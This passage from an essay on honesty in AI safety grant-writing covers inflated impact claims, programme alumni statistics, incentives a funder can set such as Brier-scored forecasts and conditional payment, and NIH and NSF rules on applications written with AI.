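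A funder that pays only for research results would rightly reject an application containing this paragraph, because it would get almost nothing for its money. Even the $60,000 test might fail with such a funder. Without the career benefit, the main estimate falls from 3.2 to 1.5 QARYs per $1 million, which is below the invented bar of 2.5. If you tell a research funder that half of the benefit is to your career, it has reason to ignore that half.

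An applicant can choose a funder that counts training as a benefit, or argue for the project on its research alone and mention the career benefit in only one sentence. Hiding inexperience is unfair, because inexperience affects the research's chance of success.

### A programme's public claim

Training programmes face the same temptation when they describe their alumni, and none of the 17 in the audit described earlier had published results for a comparison group. Suppose that an invented fellowship advertises that "90% of alumni work in AI safety". The full claim might be:

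> Of the 80 people who completed the fellowship in 2024 and 2025, 50 (63%) answered our survey in March 2026. 45 of those 50 were spending most of their paid working time on AI safety. Of the 40 applicants we narrowly rejected, 20 replied, and 14 of those 20 were also spending most of their paid working time on AI safety.

The 90% figure was correct for the alumni who replied. The true rate for all 80 alumni could be anywhere from 56%, if none of those who didn't reply work in the field, to 94%, if all of them do. The definition excludes volunteers and people who do a little safety work in another job. The date matters because some alumni will have changed jobs since.

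The comparison with rejected applicants changes the claim most. Of those who replied, 70% also worked in AI safety, so the difference is 20 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +42 points, and it doesn't account for selection or for people who didn't reply.

A recruitment advert is too short for all this, but it can avoid the worst of the problem with a sentence such as "In March 2026, 45 of our 80 alumni from 2024 and 2025 told us that they work mainly on AI safety." The programme can put the rest on its website.

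### Do honest applicants lose?

Many applicants will object that this advice would lose them the grant, and they may be right. Suppose that most applicants claim twice what their projects are worth and that the funder, knowing this, halves every claim. An honest applicant with a project worth 10 units claims 10, and the funder values the project at 5. A rival with a project worth 6 claims 12, and the funder values it at 6. The worse project wins because the funder can't tell which applicant was honest.

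Honest applicants therefore have to make their claims easier to believe. A named referee, a link to an earlier project that failed, or a written job offer gives the funder a reason not to halve the numbers. Applicants don't have to sound doubtful about everything. It helps to start with the strongest supported fact, so one who has already built a working prototype should say so in the opening sentence. AI safety is a small field where funders often consult the same people, so if someone discovers an exaggeration, it can hurt the applicant's later applications. This deterrent is weaker for newcomers, whom nobody knows yet.

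People who apply because they want to reduce the risk from AI also have a reason to be honest even if they wouldn't get caught exaggerating. In the pessimistic version of the $60,000 project, the grant would produce 0.095 QARYs. The same money spent on another project at the funder's bar would produce 0.15. An applicant who won the grant by exaggerating would gain six months' salary, but the field would lose 0.055 QARYs, more than half of what the project was worth. An applicant who believes the funder undervalues the work can explain why. This reason may not persuade someone who needs the money for rent, so funders shouldn't rely on conscience alone.

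### What funders can change

None of the grant-writing studies described above tested a rule meant to make applicants more honest, so the case for the following measures rests mainly on arguments about incentives.

Funders can reward candour. For example, reviewers could give credit for naming the strongest rival and the most likely way the project could fail, and score this separately from the expected benefit. Applicants would soon learn to admit harmless weaknesses, so reviewers would have to check the answers against their own findings. A funder could also stop rejecting applicants outright for admitting that the work would go ahead without the grant. If an applicant has savings but no computing budget, the funder could pay only for the computing.

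Funders can also ask every applicant for the same three numbers: the chance that the project succeeds, the chance that somebody else delivers in time, and the chance that the project goes ahead without the grant. This makes omissions obvious and makes it harder to rely on a persuasive story, though applicants can still inflate the numbers. Funders can also remove promotional words from their own forms, which takes almost no effort.

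Numbers are harder to inflate if somebody checks them later. Suppose the funder gives each forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. An applicant who believes that the chance of success is q but states p expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The expected score is lowest when p = q, so the applicant does best by stating what they believe. An applicant who believes the probability is 40% has an expected score of 0.24 if they forecast 40% and 0.40 if they forecast 80%.

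One forecast proves little, because the exaggerator will look better whenever the project succeeds, which is 40% of the time. With ten independent forecasts of this kind, the exaggerator scores better only about 5% of the time. Few applicants will make ten forecasts for one funder, so funders would have to share the scores or ask for several small forecasts per project. They would also have to reward accuracy rather than success, or applicants would forecast only what they were sure to achieve.

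Making part of a grant depend on results makes exaggeration immediately expensive for the applicant. For example, a funder could let a researcher choose between $60,000 now and $45,000 now plus $30,000 if the test works. The second offer is worth more on average only to someone who thinks success is more likely than not. A researcher who privately believes the chance is 40% would expect $57,000 from it and should take the first. One who believes the chance is 80% would expect $69,000 from it.

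But the choice also depends on savings. A newcomer with rent to pay may take the guaranteed $60,000 despite being confident, and a wealthy applicant may gamble. Both sides have to agree in advance what "works" means. If payment depends on a published paper, the researcher has a reason to publish one whether or not the test is good.

### Applications written with AI

An applicant can ask an AI model for a polished impact statement and have it in seconds. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied how American grant applications have changed since such tools became common. They obtained every proposal that two large universities had sent to NIH and NSF with start dates from 2021 to 2025, along with the public abstracts of all funded projects. They estimated AI use by comparing the wording of each abstract with that of abstracts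 from 2021 and of AI-rewritten versions of those 2021 abstracts. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023. Applicants fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI in their abstracts and one with signs of it in roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

At NIH, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. At NSF, the link was not significant. Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with the same person's other proposals, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the result, but researchers may have used AI more on the proposals they cared about most. The NIH projects with more AI use later produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

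At both agencies, proposals with more signs of AI use were closer in content to recently funded work. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) quotes Qian's guess that reviewers favour incremental projects that look easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants propose such projects. If AI safety proposals are also becoming more like recently funded work, they may become easier to fund but less valuable, since somebody else is more likely to do a project that resembles last year's grants.

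NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) announced that from 25 September 2025 the agency would not consider applications if AI had substantially developed them or any section of them. NIH still allows limited use of AI to reduce administrative work, but the announcement doesn't specify which uses are acceptable. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year because some had been submitting very large numbers, though only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. NIH also bans its reviewers from using AI to write their critiques.

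The *NIH Policy Notice* from Washington University in St. Louis warns researchers that NIH may penalize a violation by referring the case for investigation as possible misconduct, withholding future awards, or suspending or ending a grant. According to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, the university requires its researchers to certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop any section. NSF is more permissive. According to Qian and colleagues, its guidance holds researchers responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose their use of AI.

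These rules apply to US government grants. Private funders of AI safety research can set their own, so applicants should check each form. Where a funder allows AI, it is probably most useful for criticising a draft, for example by searching for rival projects or listing ways the plan could fail. Applicants should check the results and estimate the probabilities themselves, because a model can produce a plausible figure, such as 40%, without information about their savings or whether they would really turn down the other job. A disclosure can be short: "I used an AI model to shorten this application and to look for similar projects. The plan and the estimates are mine."
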